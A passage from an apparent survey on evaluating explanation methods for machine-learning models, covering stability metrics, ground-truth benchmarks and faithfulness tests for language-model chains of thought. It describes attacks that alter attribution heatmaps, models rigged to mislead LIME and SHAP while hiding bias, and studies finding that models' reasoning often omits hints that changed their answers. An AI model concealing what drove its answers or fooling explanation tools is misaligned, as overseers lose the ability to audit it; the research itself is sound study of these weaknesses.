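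The constant method, which always credits the first score, does worse. From A it forecasts 0.50. From B it counts the rise in the first score from 0.49 to 0.50 as a gain and forecasts 0.52. The forecasts differ by 0.02, which divided by the distance of 0.028 gives 0.71. Over all neighbours of A within 0.1, the worst scores are about 0.71 for the gradient and 1.21 for the constant method. The Lipschitz metric ranks them in the opposite order, with 100 for the gradient and 0 for the constant method.

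However, neighbouring explanations can score well on this metric by being wrong in the same way. Converting the Shapley attributions to rates, as for infidelity, gives a forecast of about 0.51 for the midpoint from both A and B. The two forecasts agree perfectly, so the pair scores 0, but the lender would give the midpoint a rating of 0.50.

Ayyar and colleagues used both metrics on seven explanation methods for an image classifier. On photographs of Mexican buildings, the Lipschitz scores ranged from 1.76 to 13.51. On Local Surrogate Stability, six of the seven methods scored between 0.0019 and 0.0021, including the one with the worst Lipschitz score. The second metric was probably uninformative here, because several of the methods produce maps of how much weight the network gives each part of the image. Those values are not rates of change, so predictions made from them mean little. It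 is also possible, though less likely, that the model changed wherever those explanations did.

Relative representation stability divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the model's internal values. For example, a program could compute the lender's rating as x2 + max(0, x1 − x2). Between A and B, the second part falls from 0.02 to 0, a change of 100%, while each credit score changes by only about 4%. Dividing by the larger change offsets much of the gradient's jump. But this metric requires access to the model's internals, and two programs that return the same ratings could get different stability scores because their internal values differ.

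### Attacks that alter the input

If explanations can jump, someone can make them jump on purpose. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, attacked heatmaps of images. Subhash and colleagues describe the procedure, which searches step by step for an altered image that looks the same to a person and keeps its predicted label but has a very different heatmap. The attacker can choose among several goals. One is to reduce the total importance of the k pixels that originally ranked highest:

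minimise Σ φᵢ(x′), summed over the original top k pixels, with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

An attacker can also aim to raise the importance of a chosen region or to move the heatmap's centre of mass. In a medical image, such a change could draw a doctor's attention away from a tumour while the model's diagnosis stayed the same.

Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) traced the weakness to the shape of the surfaces formed by inputs that get the same output. The gradient is always perpendicular to such a surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a small move along it can change the gradient's direction a lot while leaving the output the same. According to Subhash and colleagues, Dombrowski and colleagues found that these surfaces are highly curved in neural networks.

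The two-score model has the sharpest possible bend. The applicants with a rating of 0.51 lie on two straight edges that meet at a right angle where both scores are 0.51. The first score is 0.51 all along one edge, and the second score is 0.51 all along the other. A is on one edge and B is on the other. Changing A into B keeps the rating the same but lowers the top feature's credit from 1 to 0, so it is a successful attack on the gradient. In large networks the attacker has far more directions to move in, and Sarpong and Commey consider it well documented that attackers can produce arbitrary attribution maps while barely changing the prediction.

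This kind of attack is a good practical reason to want continuity. An explanation with a small L cannot change much when the input barely changes, so the attack can do little. If the concern is an attacker, the worst case is the right thing to measure, because an attacker will look for the nearby input that changes the explanation most.

### Attacks that alter the model

A developer who wants to hide a model's bias can build the model so that its explanations are misleading, without changing the inputs. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2019) describes models that detect the altered inputs both methods rely on and make unbiased predictions for them, while making biased predictions about real people.

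A small change to the lender's formula has the same effect. Suppose the lender secretly rates every real applicant by x3 alone, but returns the better credit score whenever any of the three features is exactly 0, which never happens with a real applicant. A's rating is then 0.80, all of it due to x3, so a correct attribution is (0, 0, 0.80). The Shapley calculation sets at least one feature to 0 in seven of the eight combinations it evaluates, and the formula returns the better credit score for all seven. The resulting attribution is (0.36, 0.34, 0.10), which gives x3 only an eighth of the total even though it alone determines every real applicant's rating.

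This trick doesn't affect the gradient, which depends only on tiny changes around A, where the secret rule applies. The gradient there is (0, 0, 1). The two kinds of method are therefore vulnerable to different attacks, the gradient to small changes in the input and the Shapley attribution to odd behaviour on inputs far away.

No continuity metric would detect this lender's misleading Shapley attribution, because the attribution changes only slightly when A's features change slightly. Continuity makes it harder for an attacker to alter the explanation of a fixed model, but it does not protect against the model's developer.

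### Running the same method twice

Like LIME, the sampled versions of SHAP use random numbers. Schiller and colleagues measure consistency by running a method M more times on the same input with different random seeds and averaging the similarity to the first result:

repeatability = (1 / M) × Σ sim(φ, φᵐ), summed from m = 1 to M

The same explanations can count as similar by one measure and dissimilar by another. Schiller and colleagues explained the uncertainty of a model that predicts wine quality from 11 features. In one setting, SHAP's repeatability was 0.964 by cosine similarity, which compares the overall direction of two attributions, but 0.005 by rank correlation, which means the order of the features was close to random from one run to the next.

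SHAP also had the best relative input stability in that setting, at 4.5, compared with 24 to 26 for three methods that work back through the network and 510 for LIME. Its attributions were spread almost evenly over the 11 features. This may explain the odd combination of results, because sets of nearly equal values have high cosine similarity, but a little noise is enough to reorder them. Evenness cannot fully explain the results, though, because LIME's attributions were almost as even.

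Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask a more practical question, which is how far down the ranking a reader can trust the order. They run a method 50 times on one input and estimate the spread of each feature's attribution. For any two features, they then measure how little the two spreads, p and q, overlap:

d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

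The result is 0 if the spreads are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is "k-stable" if k is the largest number for which the top k features are all at least 0.9 apart from one another.

They compared methods on four tabular datasets, with 50 inputs from each. For a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's on every input in two of the datasets, and on 74% and 96% of inputs in the other two. A third method, DiCE, was often little better than random numbers.

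A low k does not always mean that the method is bad, as Conti and colleagues acknowledge. A's exact Shapley values are 0.265 and 0.245, only 0.02 apart. If the spreads are bell curves of equal width, the two features pass the threshold only when each has a standard deviation below about 0.0075. Estimating the values that precisely by sampling random orders of arrival would take more than 1,000 orders per run. With fewer, the ranking would be unreliable because the two scores matter almost equally. That is useful for a reader to know, and a single run would not show it.

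### Ordinary changes instead of worst cases

Most deployed models face sensor noise, retraining and gradual changes in their data more often than they face attackers. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an Explanation Reliability Index for these conditions. They calculate the "drift", the average distance between the original explanation and the explanation after a small, ordinary change, and convert it to a score between 0 and 1:

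index = 1 / (1 + drift)

If the only change is from A to B, the index is 0.41 for the gradient, 0.97 for the Shapley attribution and 1 for the constant method.

The formula is little more than average sensitivity on a new scale, but the proposal applies it to more kinds of change. One version compares explanations from successive stages of a model's training, and another compares neighbouring moments in a time series. A third tests redundancy, for example by adding a temperature in Fahrenheit to data that already has it in Celsius, which should not change how much temperature matters.

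The lender example shows why redundancy is worth testing. If the first agency's score appears twice in the data, A's Shapley values become about 0.173 for each copy and 0.163 for the second agency's score. The first agency's total credit rises from 0.265 to 0.347 just because its score is duplicated. However, the index handles duplicates crudely, because it discards the duplicate's credit instead of adding it to the original's. A method that divided the correct total equally between two copies would still lose points.

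The constant explanation is a problem here too. Sengupta and colleagues tested it by fitting a simple predictive model on the features that each explanation ranked highest. Gradient-times-input scored only 0.21 for reliability over time, but its top features accounted for 87% of the variation in the target. A constant explanation scored a perfect 1.0, but its top features accounted for none of the variation. They conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient, and recommend combining the reliability index with a minimum standard of usefulness.

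The benchmark results need caution because they include a negative drift for SHAP, which is impossible if drift is an average distance. Random explanations also drifted less over time than Integrated Gradients on all three datasets in the main comparison, although a reliability test should presumably rank them last. The proposal's main value is probably its list of ordinary changes to test, since a lender is far more likely to retrain its model or receive the same score twice than to face someone making small changes to applicants' data near a rating boundary.

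## Tests against a known right answer

Another way to judge an explanation is to compare it with the right one, which researchers call the ground truth. This can mean at least three things: what people would point to, what generated the label in the data, or what the model actually uses.

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a network trained on its past ratings, and x3 is the applicant's income. A loan officer asked to explain A's rating might point to income. The rule that produced the past ratings uses the two credit scores. But the network may have learned to use only the first score, x1, because if no applicant's two scores differ by more than 0.05, the first score alone is always within 0.05 of the rating. In that case, an attribution that gives x1 all the credit is wrong if the right answer is the loan officer's explanation, incomplete if it is the rule behind the past ratings,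 and exactly right if it is what the network uses.

Agreement with people's marks shows only that an explanation is plausible, and agreement with a dataset's rule shows that it is faithful only if the model learned that rule. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the dataset's rule from what the model actually relies on, and they use the latter as the ground truth even when the model relies on something it shouldn't. An online catalogue of metrics from DFKI, a German AI research centre, adds that a dataset built around a rule should ideally allow only one valid reason for each label, but that many don't.

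### Regions that people have marked

The oldest tests of this kind use marks that people made. For some datasets, annotators highlighted the words or regions that justify a label. Others reuse outlines that people drew for another purpose, such as boxes around objects in photographs.

Two scores are common for images. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the marked region. Intersection over union keeps only the heatmap pixels above some threshold, then divides the area they share with the marked region by the total area the two cover together.

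*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) describes faults in both the pointing game and intersection over union. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a method that always points to the centre of the picture scores well in the pointing game. Intersection over union favours a heatmap that covers the whole object, although a classifier may need only part of the object.

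Both scores also assume that the model uses the object to make its prediction. Arras and colleagues cite classifiers that failed to recognise a cow on a beach, and one that detected a "herd of sheep" in an empty green landscape. A faithful heatmap for such a model would highlight the grass, and both scores would count that as an error. Testing only correct and confident predictions, as some researchers do, doesn't solve the problem, because a model can confidently identify a cow from the grass around it.

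### Data built around a known rule

Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the data themselves. Arras and colleagues used computer-drawn scenes of 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface, with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The background carries no information, and the question determines which object matters. Their test set, CLEVR-XAI, has 10,000 images and about 140,000 questions. Each question comes with a mask, a map of the pixels that count as relevant.

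They proposed two scores that do not require the heatmap to fill the mask:

mass accuracy = attribution inside the mask / total attribution

rank accuracy = number of the top K pixels that lie inside the mask / K

K is the number of pixels in the mask. Negative attributions must first be removed or made positive. Mass accuracy is easier to do well on, because a heatmap with all its weight on one small part of the sphere gets a perfect score. The same heatmap might do badly on rank accuracy.

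The 39,761 simple questions each concern a single object, so the mask is clear. The 100,000 complex questions involve comparing, counting or relating objects. Although Arras and colleagues knew the exact program behind every answer, they found no unique way to define which objects were relevant, so they made several masks for each question. For one question about objects the same size as a small brown sphere, the narrowest mask contains only the sphere. The next adds the three other small objects, and a third also adds a large purple cylinder that an intermediate step of the question picks out.

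The scores also depend on how a method's output becomes a heatmap. Most methods give three numbers per pixel, one per colour channel. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining them and reported the best result for each method and score. This treats the methods equally, but it probably overstates how well they all work in practice, because someone explaining an ordinary model has no mask for choosing the best combination.

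For tabular data, OpenXAI generates points in clusters, and the most accurate possible model of those points would have a known attribution in each cluster. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) object that an imperfect trained model may not match it. For logistic regression, a simple model that weights each feature and adds the results, OpenXAI instead takes the weights as the right answer for every input. Its metrics include how many of the top features match and how many also have the right rank or sign. The gradient of such a model is always proportional to its weights, so the gradient method is guaranteed a perfect ranking.

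A model can be perfectly accurate on data built around a known rule without having learned that rule. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images whose labels were meant to depend on objects both at the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A test based on the intended rule would have penalised a heatmap for correctly leaving out the centre.

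### Planted and combined content

Other researchers start from real photographs and control only part of each image. BAM, a benchmark that Yang and Kim published in 2019, pastes objects such as dogs onto scenes such as bedrooms and labels each image with both its object and its scene. One model learns to classify the object and another the scene. A faithful explanation method should highlight different regions for the two models. Mosaic tests put pictures of several classes side by side, and the "Focus" score measures how much of the attribution falls on pictures of the class being explained.

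A weakness of these tests is that a model's high accuracy on one part of an image does not show that it ignores the rest. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this on a similar dataset from 2020, in which the background of each photograph perfectly predicted whether the animal was a dog or a bird. The dataset's designers found that their model was accurate on the background alone and concluded that a correct attribution should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was accurate on the background alone, on the animal alone and on both together.

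Their solution was to make the original content useless. The procedure has three steps:

1. Keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. With r = 0.5, the labels are random, so nothing in the original images predicts them.
2. Change the images according to their new labels, for instance by adding a watermark to every positive image.
3. Train a model. Without using the change, its expected accuracy cannot exceed the larger of r and 1 − r.

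A model that reaches 95% accuracy when r = 0.5 must be using the watermark. The right answer is the whole region where a watermark could appear, including in images without one, because the model may treat its absence as the sign of a negative image. The score is the share of the attribution, ignoring signs, that falls inside this region:

Attr% = Σ |φᵢ| inside the region / Σ |φᵢ| over the whole input

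Zhou and colleagues trained 100 image models to tell apart pairs of similar bird species, with one of five changes planted in each: a watermark, blur, noise, or a shift in brightness or hue. About 70 of the models passed 95% accuracy. For these, Attr%, the share of attribution inside the changed region, should have been close to 100%. SHAP did best of the five methods tested, but it averaged only 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, where a random heatmap would have scored 40%. The methods were often better at detecting a watermark's presence than its absence.

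The gap from 100% may slightly overstate how badly the attributions fail. High accuracy guarantees that the planted change determines the class in nearly every case, but an attribution usually explains the model's score. Other pixels could move that score from 0.99 to 0.95 without changing the class, and they would then deserve some credit. This seems unlikely to explain a gap of 31 points.

The same design works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Because the labels were random, the model could have reached its accuracy of over 97% only by using the articles. Yet articles received 8.6% of the model's attention weights, the internal numbers that set how much each word's representation counts towards the result. That was only slightly more than their 7.9% share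 of the words. One possible reason is that the network mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies attention, so a noun's representation may already include information about the article in front of it.

They also tested models that first select a rationale and then classify the review from the selected words alone. Most of these rationales were nearly perfect. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of the review matched the label. Some models then missed relevant articles in that half and selected irrelevant ones from the other.

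When r is between 0.5 and 1, the original image partly predicts the label, so the right answer is no longer all or nothing. Zhou and colleagues used Shapley values to set the share of credit the planted change should get, which for a perfectly accurate model is at least 1.5 − r, or 80% when r = 0.7. SHAP followed this pattern for watermarks but not for the other changes. This "known" answer depends on one definition of importance, so someone who prefers another definition could reject it.

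### Models built by hand

A researcher who sets a model's weights by hand knows how it works. Zhang and colleagues built an image network this way to find the most common colour among several coloured patches. It detects each colour, counts the pixels and compares the totals. With 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, it is about the size of a small conventional network. By design, every patch pixel matters equally and the background doesn't matter. Pixels of the winning colour count for the answer, and pixels of the other patch colours count against it.

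Their scores are soft versions of precision and recall, where gᵢ is 1 for a relevant feature and 0 otherwise, and the attributions lie between −1 and 1:

precision = Σ |φᵢ gᵢ| / Σ |φᵢ|

recall = Σ |φᵢ gᵢ| / Σ |gᵢ|

Precision falls when a method credits irrelevant pixels, and recall falls when it misses relevant ones. Zhang and colleagues also calculate both scores separately for positive and negative contributions. This exposed a fault in DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. DeepSHAP correctly highlighted the patches but gave scores of opposite sign to some neighbouring pixels of similar colour.

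Lee and colleagues built smaller models, each with one kind of behaviour, much as programmers test one function at a time. In one model, a feature cancels the effect of another. In a second, a value of zero matters, as a heart rate of zero would in a medical model. Gradient-times-input must fail that test because it gives every feature with the value zero an attribution of zero. Methods are usually scored by the mean squared difference between their attributions and the expected ones. Through these tests, the researchers also found a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements one of the methods.

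Knowing everything about a model doesn't always determine the right attribution. For two of the twelve kinds of test in XAI-Units, Lee and colleagues list the right answer as unavailable and use max-sensitivity and infidelity instead. One of the two covers arbitrary combinations of "and", "or" and "not". They do give expected attributions for a plain "or", but this requires deciding how to divide the credit when either input would have been enough, the same question that A's rating raises.

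### Removing whole parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) trains ordinary networks on images generated so that parts can be cleanly removed. The dataset has 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To remove a beak, the program draws the same scene again without it. Half of the training images had a random number of parts removed, so a bird without a beak is a familiar input.

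The importance of part j is the fall in the score of the bird's species when that part is missing:

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

The correctness score compares the order of these falls with the order of the attribution inside each part, using ρ for rank correlation:

correctness = ½ + ½ × average of ρ

A score of 1 means the order is always right, and 0.5 means there is no relation. The table shows four of the methods on three networks. GradCAM appeared earlier. RISE repeatedly hides random regions of the image and credits those that were visible when the network's score was high.

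| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| GradCAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The highest correctness score among the 24 combinations of method and network was RISE's 0.79, which corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.58. The order of the methods also changes from one network to another.

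The methods were much better at finding which parts mattered than at ranking them. Hesse and colleagues also calculated a completeness score, which is higher when a method finds a set of parts that is enough to identify the bird and lower when it includes irrelevant ones. On VGG16, Integrated Gradients scored 0.95 for completeness but 0.67 for correctness.

LIME's overall scores of about 0.3 on this benchmark are misleading. Hesse and colleagues treated its output as a yes-or-no map of important regions. They could not calculate correctness or the ability to distinguish between species from such a map, so they entered zero for both. But LIME does produce a weight for each region, so the zeros reflect how they set up the test. On completeness, LIME scored between 0.86 and 0.91.

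Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this approach to other kinds of data. For binary images, they reduced the birds to black-and-white silhouettes. For time series, they followed the outline of each silhouette and recorded its distance from a central point. For tables, they varied each of three features from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and measured how far the output fell when one feature dropped by one step.

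One advantage of this approach is that the right answer comes from the trained model's own behaviour, so the model need not be accurate. Their time-series classifier was not, with an F1 score of 0.63. Their main measure, SIM, is the overlap between the attribution and the right answer when each adds up to 1:

SIM = Σ min(φⱼ, gⱼ)

| Method | Binary images | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
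| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |

The gradient's near-perfect score on tables is weak evidence of its general quality, because the right answer in this test, the fall in the output after a step of 0.01, is almost the definition of a gradient. If the right answer had been the effect of setting a feature to zero, the ranking might have been quite different.

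Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP may have scored only 0.007 because it treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature and used a simplified choice of background data. On the binary images, the order reversed under a second score, which measures how well a heatmap separates relevant from irrelevant pixels. LIME led with 0.932, while the gradient got 0.500, no better than chance.

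### Two right answers for applicant A

The lender's original formula, max(x1, x2), shows how much the scores depend on which right answer is used. One right answer comes from the formula's design, in which x1 and x2 matter and x3 doesn't. Another comes from removing one feature at a time, as FunnyBirds does, which gives the occlusion result, (0.02, 0, 0). The table scores the gradient, (1, 0, 0), and the Shapley attribution, (0.265, 0.245, 0), against both right answers. For recall, each attribution is divided by its largest value.

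| Right answer | Score | Gradient | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design: x1 and x2 | Share of attribution inside (mass accuracy, Attr%) | 1 | 1 |
| Design: x1 and x2 | Recall | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Removal: (0.02, 0, 0) | FunnyBirds correctness | 1 | 0.93 |
| Removal: (0.02, 0, 0) | SIM | 1 | 0.52 |

When the right answer is based on the model's design, the Shapley attribution does as well as the gradient or better, because it credits both scores. The gradient is perfect if the right answer is instead based on removing inputs. Both right answers are valid, since the formula uses both scores and removing x2 changes nothing. The choice of metric also matters. Measuring the share of attribution inside the region hides the gradient's omission of x2, and rank correlation hides most of the difference between the removal effects (0.02 and 0) and the Shapley values (0.265 and 0.245).

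Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their version, which removes one part at a time, assumes the model handles each part separately, though a real network need not. They defend this as a necessary simplification, partly because most attributions also give each feature its own number. For the lender, the simplification hides the fact that x2 could almost replace x1. Zhou and colleagues raise the same objection to ordinary removal tests.

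### How these tests differ from faithfulness tests

Tests that change an input or a model can be run on almost any model, including one already in use, but they don't provide a right answer to check the explanation against. If removing the top-ranked pixels barely lowers the model's score, the explanation may be wrong, the pixels may be redundant, or the altered image may have confused the model. Tests with a known right answer can distinguish these cases, and most of them leave the input unaltered, but their results hold only for the model and data that the researchers constructed.

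FunnyBirds belongs partly to both groups. It finds its right answer by removing features and measuring the change, as an input-change test does. The removal is cleaner, because the program redraws the scene and the network has seen incomplete birds before. But the answer still depends on the choice to remove parts one at a time, and Hesse and colleagues put "ground-truth" in quotation marks when they describe these scores.

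It is uncertain how far results from constructed cases carry over to ordinary models. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that fails in a controlled setting can't be relied on elsewhere. They use their test to find failures and accept that passing it proves little. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a method is faithful for every model in some class.

That logic is sound against a claim about all models, but users usually care about trained models, and a hand-built model may be unlike any of them. The colour detector in AttributionLab responds fully to one exact shade and not at all to a shade one step away in a single colour channel. Few trained networks are likely to respond to such a narrow range. A gradient method could fail on this detector and still work reasonably well on a smoother network.

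In Hesse and colleagues' results, the ranking of methods changed between three networks trained on the same birds, so there is little reason to expect a ranking to hold when the images change too. They think their findings translate well to real photographs, mainly because several match earlier studies, but they recommend using their benchmark alongside tests on natural images.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that before explaining a model, its developers could train a similar one that must rely on a known feature, such as a watermark, and check that their explanation method finds it. This makes the test case more like the real one, but it covers only the kinds of feature that someone thought to plant.

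### The case for doing without a right answer

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* argues that comparison with a fixed answer is a mistake, and proposes three principles for any score:

- The score should not always favour the same explanation for different inputs.
- It should not always favour the same explanation for different models.
- It should not depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike the data.

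The first principle counts against using a logistic regression model's weights as the right answer for every applicant. The second lender averages the two scores, so each has a weight of 0.5. For an applicant with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the first contributes 0.45 to the rating and the second 0.05. The equal weights correctly describe how sensitive the rating is to each score, but not how much each score contributed. The objection is therefore sound for attributions that divide credit, but much weaker for gradients, which measure sensitivity.

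The second principle rules out fixed masks, which stay the same whatever the model does. It allows hand-built models and the removal of parts, because in both cases the right answer depends on the model. The paper adds that rank-based scores can't distinguish a model with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 from one with weights of 0.99 and 0.98. This limitation comes from comparing only ranks, so SIM, which compares amounts, would separate the two.

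The paper's own metric, AXE, works as follows for a model with yes-or-no outputs:

1. Take the n features that the explanation ranks highest for an input.
2. Find the k other inputs in the data that are closest to it on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the input from its outputs for those neighbours.
4. Repeat this for every input, and report how often the prediction is right.

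Suppose the first lender accepts anyone with a rating of at least 0.50, which includes A, and that no applicant's two scores differ by more than 0.05. If an explanation names x1, A's neighbours have first scores of about 0.51, so the lender accepted them too and the explanation gets full marks on AXE. If it names x2, the neighbours have second scores of about 0.49 and first scores anywhere from 0.44 to 0.54. If those first scores are evenly spread, the lender refused most of the neighbours, and AXE marks the explanation wrong. AXE reaches this sensible result without altering any inputs.

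For an applicant with scores of 0.71 and 0.69, however, the lender accepted everyone with a similar score from either agency. Both scores therefore predict the output, so an explanation that names only the lower score does as well as one that names the score that set the rating.

The main experiment tested AXE on rigged models like the lender who secretly used x3. Each model used a protected feature, race or gender, to make decisions about real people, but caused LIME or SHAP to identify a harmless feature instead. The experimenters then wrote explanations that named either the protected feature or the harmless one. AXE scored the true explanations higher in all 10 set-ups, whereas PGI did so in 7 and PGU in 3. AXE has a clear advantage here because it uses only real inputs, on which the rigged models always use the protected feature. But the false explanations still scored between 0.68 and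 0.77, so an AXE score of 0.7 on its own would not show that an explanation was true.

This experiment also depends on a known right answer, because the experimenters knew which explanations were true only by having built the bias into the models. AXE can score explanations of an ordinary model without a known right answer, but the best evidence that its scores are meaningful comes from a test that had one.

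## The same properties in explanations of language models

People can ask a language model why it gave an answer, and many models also write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. Neither the model's reply nor its chain of thought contains feature scores to compare with a change in the output, so a tester has to work out what the text implies about the model's behaviour, then check whether the model behaves that way. Researchers test explanations of a model's internal parts differently, by switching parts off or trying to recover the internal state from a description of it.

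### The hint test

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but answers C once the tester adds that a professor thinks the answer is C. The remark changed the answer, so a faithful account of the model's reasons should mention it. The hint test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the answer in the cue.
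4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases acknowledge the cue.

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) counts a chain of thought as a failure if it mentions the cue but does not give it as the reason for the answer.

Early results were poor. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young ran the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, the newest from early 2026. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

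The rate also depends on the hint and on how the text is classified. Across the 12 models, the rate was 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for hints that appealed to someone's opinion. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. When Young used three methods to classify the text for the same 10,276 changed answers, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

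A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as the models suppressing what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that a final answer is short and leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider option C first, and the model might then find an argument for C that determines its answer. The chain of thought would then be a correct but incomplete explanation. The hint test can't distinguish this case from one where the model invented the argument to justify the hinted answer.

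Nor does a good result on planted hints guarantee faithful explanations elsewhere. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to give more faithful reasoning. The gain was 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 on a more general set of questions, according to Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*

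### Editing the input

Karvonen and colleagues look for causes that nobody planted. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE, takes many prompts, most of them from real conversations, collects 30 responses to each, and flags surprising behaviour. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). It gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the pipeline renamed the two parameters to a and b. The explanation that misleading names caused the error passes this test, while the explanation that poor arithmetic caused it fails, because the arithmetic was the same in both versions.

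An investigation costs about $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects of the edits as known answers, because the explanations the pipeline writes from them are often convincing but may be partly wrong.

### Editing the explanation

Some metrics edit the explanation and keep the question the same. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these metrics on four older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. In the "flip test", the model edits its explanation as little as possible to make it support a different answer. It then answers the question again in a new session, where it is given the edited explanation. If the answer changes as intended, the original explanation counts as faithful.

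The other metric is a composite of three scores:

- the share of questions generated from the explanation that the explanation can answer
- whether the answer changes when the model rewrites the explanation to support another option
- whether the model reports too little information once the words it named as important are gone

The composite and the flip test overlap, but their results differed on 48.3% of the explanations for ECQA, a set of 310 commonsense questions, and on 50.4% across all six datasets. The results of two unrelated metrics would differ about as often if either metric passed half the explanations.

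The cut-off probably accounts for some of this disagreement. The composite runs from 0 to 1, and Dhaini and colleagues called an explanation faithful if it scored at or above the 75th percentile for its dataset, which should pass about a quarter of the explanations. But on ECQA, an average of 104 out of 310 passed the composite and failed the flip test. That is about a third, even without counting any that passed both. Many scores must have tied at the cut-off, so a slightly higher cut-off could have changed the disagreement rate a lot.

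A more serious problem is that the flip test measures whether a model follows a text, not whether the text describes how the model reached its first answer. A model that always followed the text it was given would pass with any explanation, true or false. Dhaini and colleagues accept that neither metric reveals the model's hidden reasoning and recommend treating disagreement as uncertainty in the measurement.

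### The simulation test

If an explanation is informative about a model, it should help someone predict what the model will do next. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests this in two phases. A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a new question, and guesses the model's answer to the new one. It then guesses again with the explanation added. The explanation's value is the improvement:

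gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose the lender tells applicant A, "The first score set your rating." A reader would correctly predict that raising the first score to 0.60 raises the rating to 0.60, but might also predict that raising the second score to 0.60 changes nothing. That change would also raise the rating to 0.60. The explanation is true, but its simulation score depends on which new cases the tester picks.

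The predictor can be a person or another language model, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both. Language models cost much less than people, but they can often guess the output without the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan et al., 2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier had got wrong, so a predictor that always gave the right label would score 0.5. Given only the task description and the class names, one predictor scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so it predicted at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Adding explanations did little to raise its scores.

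The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference to the score. In a task that involved telling dentists from physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept of a dentist with words like "teeth" and another with words like "professor", but both had an average score of 0.712.

Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" stops the predictor from solving the task directly, but an explanation can still raise scores by revealing what the labels stand for. Poché and colleagues found that a dummy explanation that only named the class the classifier had chosen beat every real concept-based method this way. They recommend including such a dummy in every comparison and testing more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong. Stronger instructions may not solve this problem. Hase and Potts warned their predictor that guessing the correct answer would not work, but when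 Poché and colleagues explicitly told theirs to imitate the classifier, scores generally fell.

The benchmark CRAFTER-XAI-Bench avoids familiar tasks. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) trained three agents to play a survival game with different goals, such as finding diamonds or avoiding attacking monsters. For each explanation of an agent's behaviour, a language model writes five predictions, each giving a change to the game and the action the agent should then take. A program makes each change and runs the agent. The score is the share of predictions that are correct.

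| Explanation | Simulation score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without explanation tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Dashboard of raw tool outputs | 0.20 | 0.26 |
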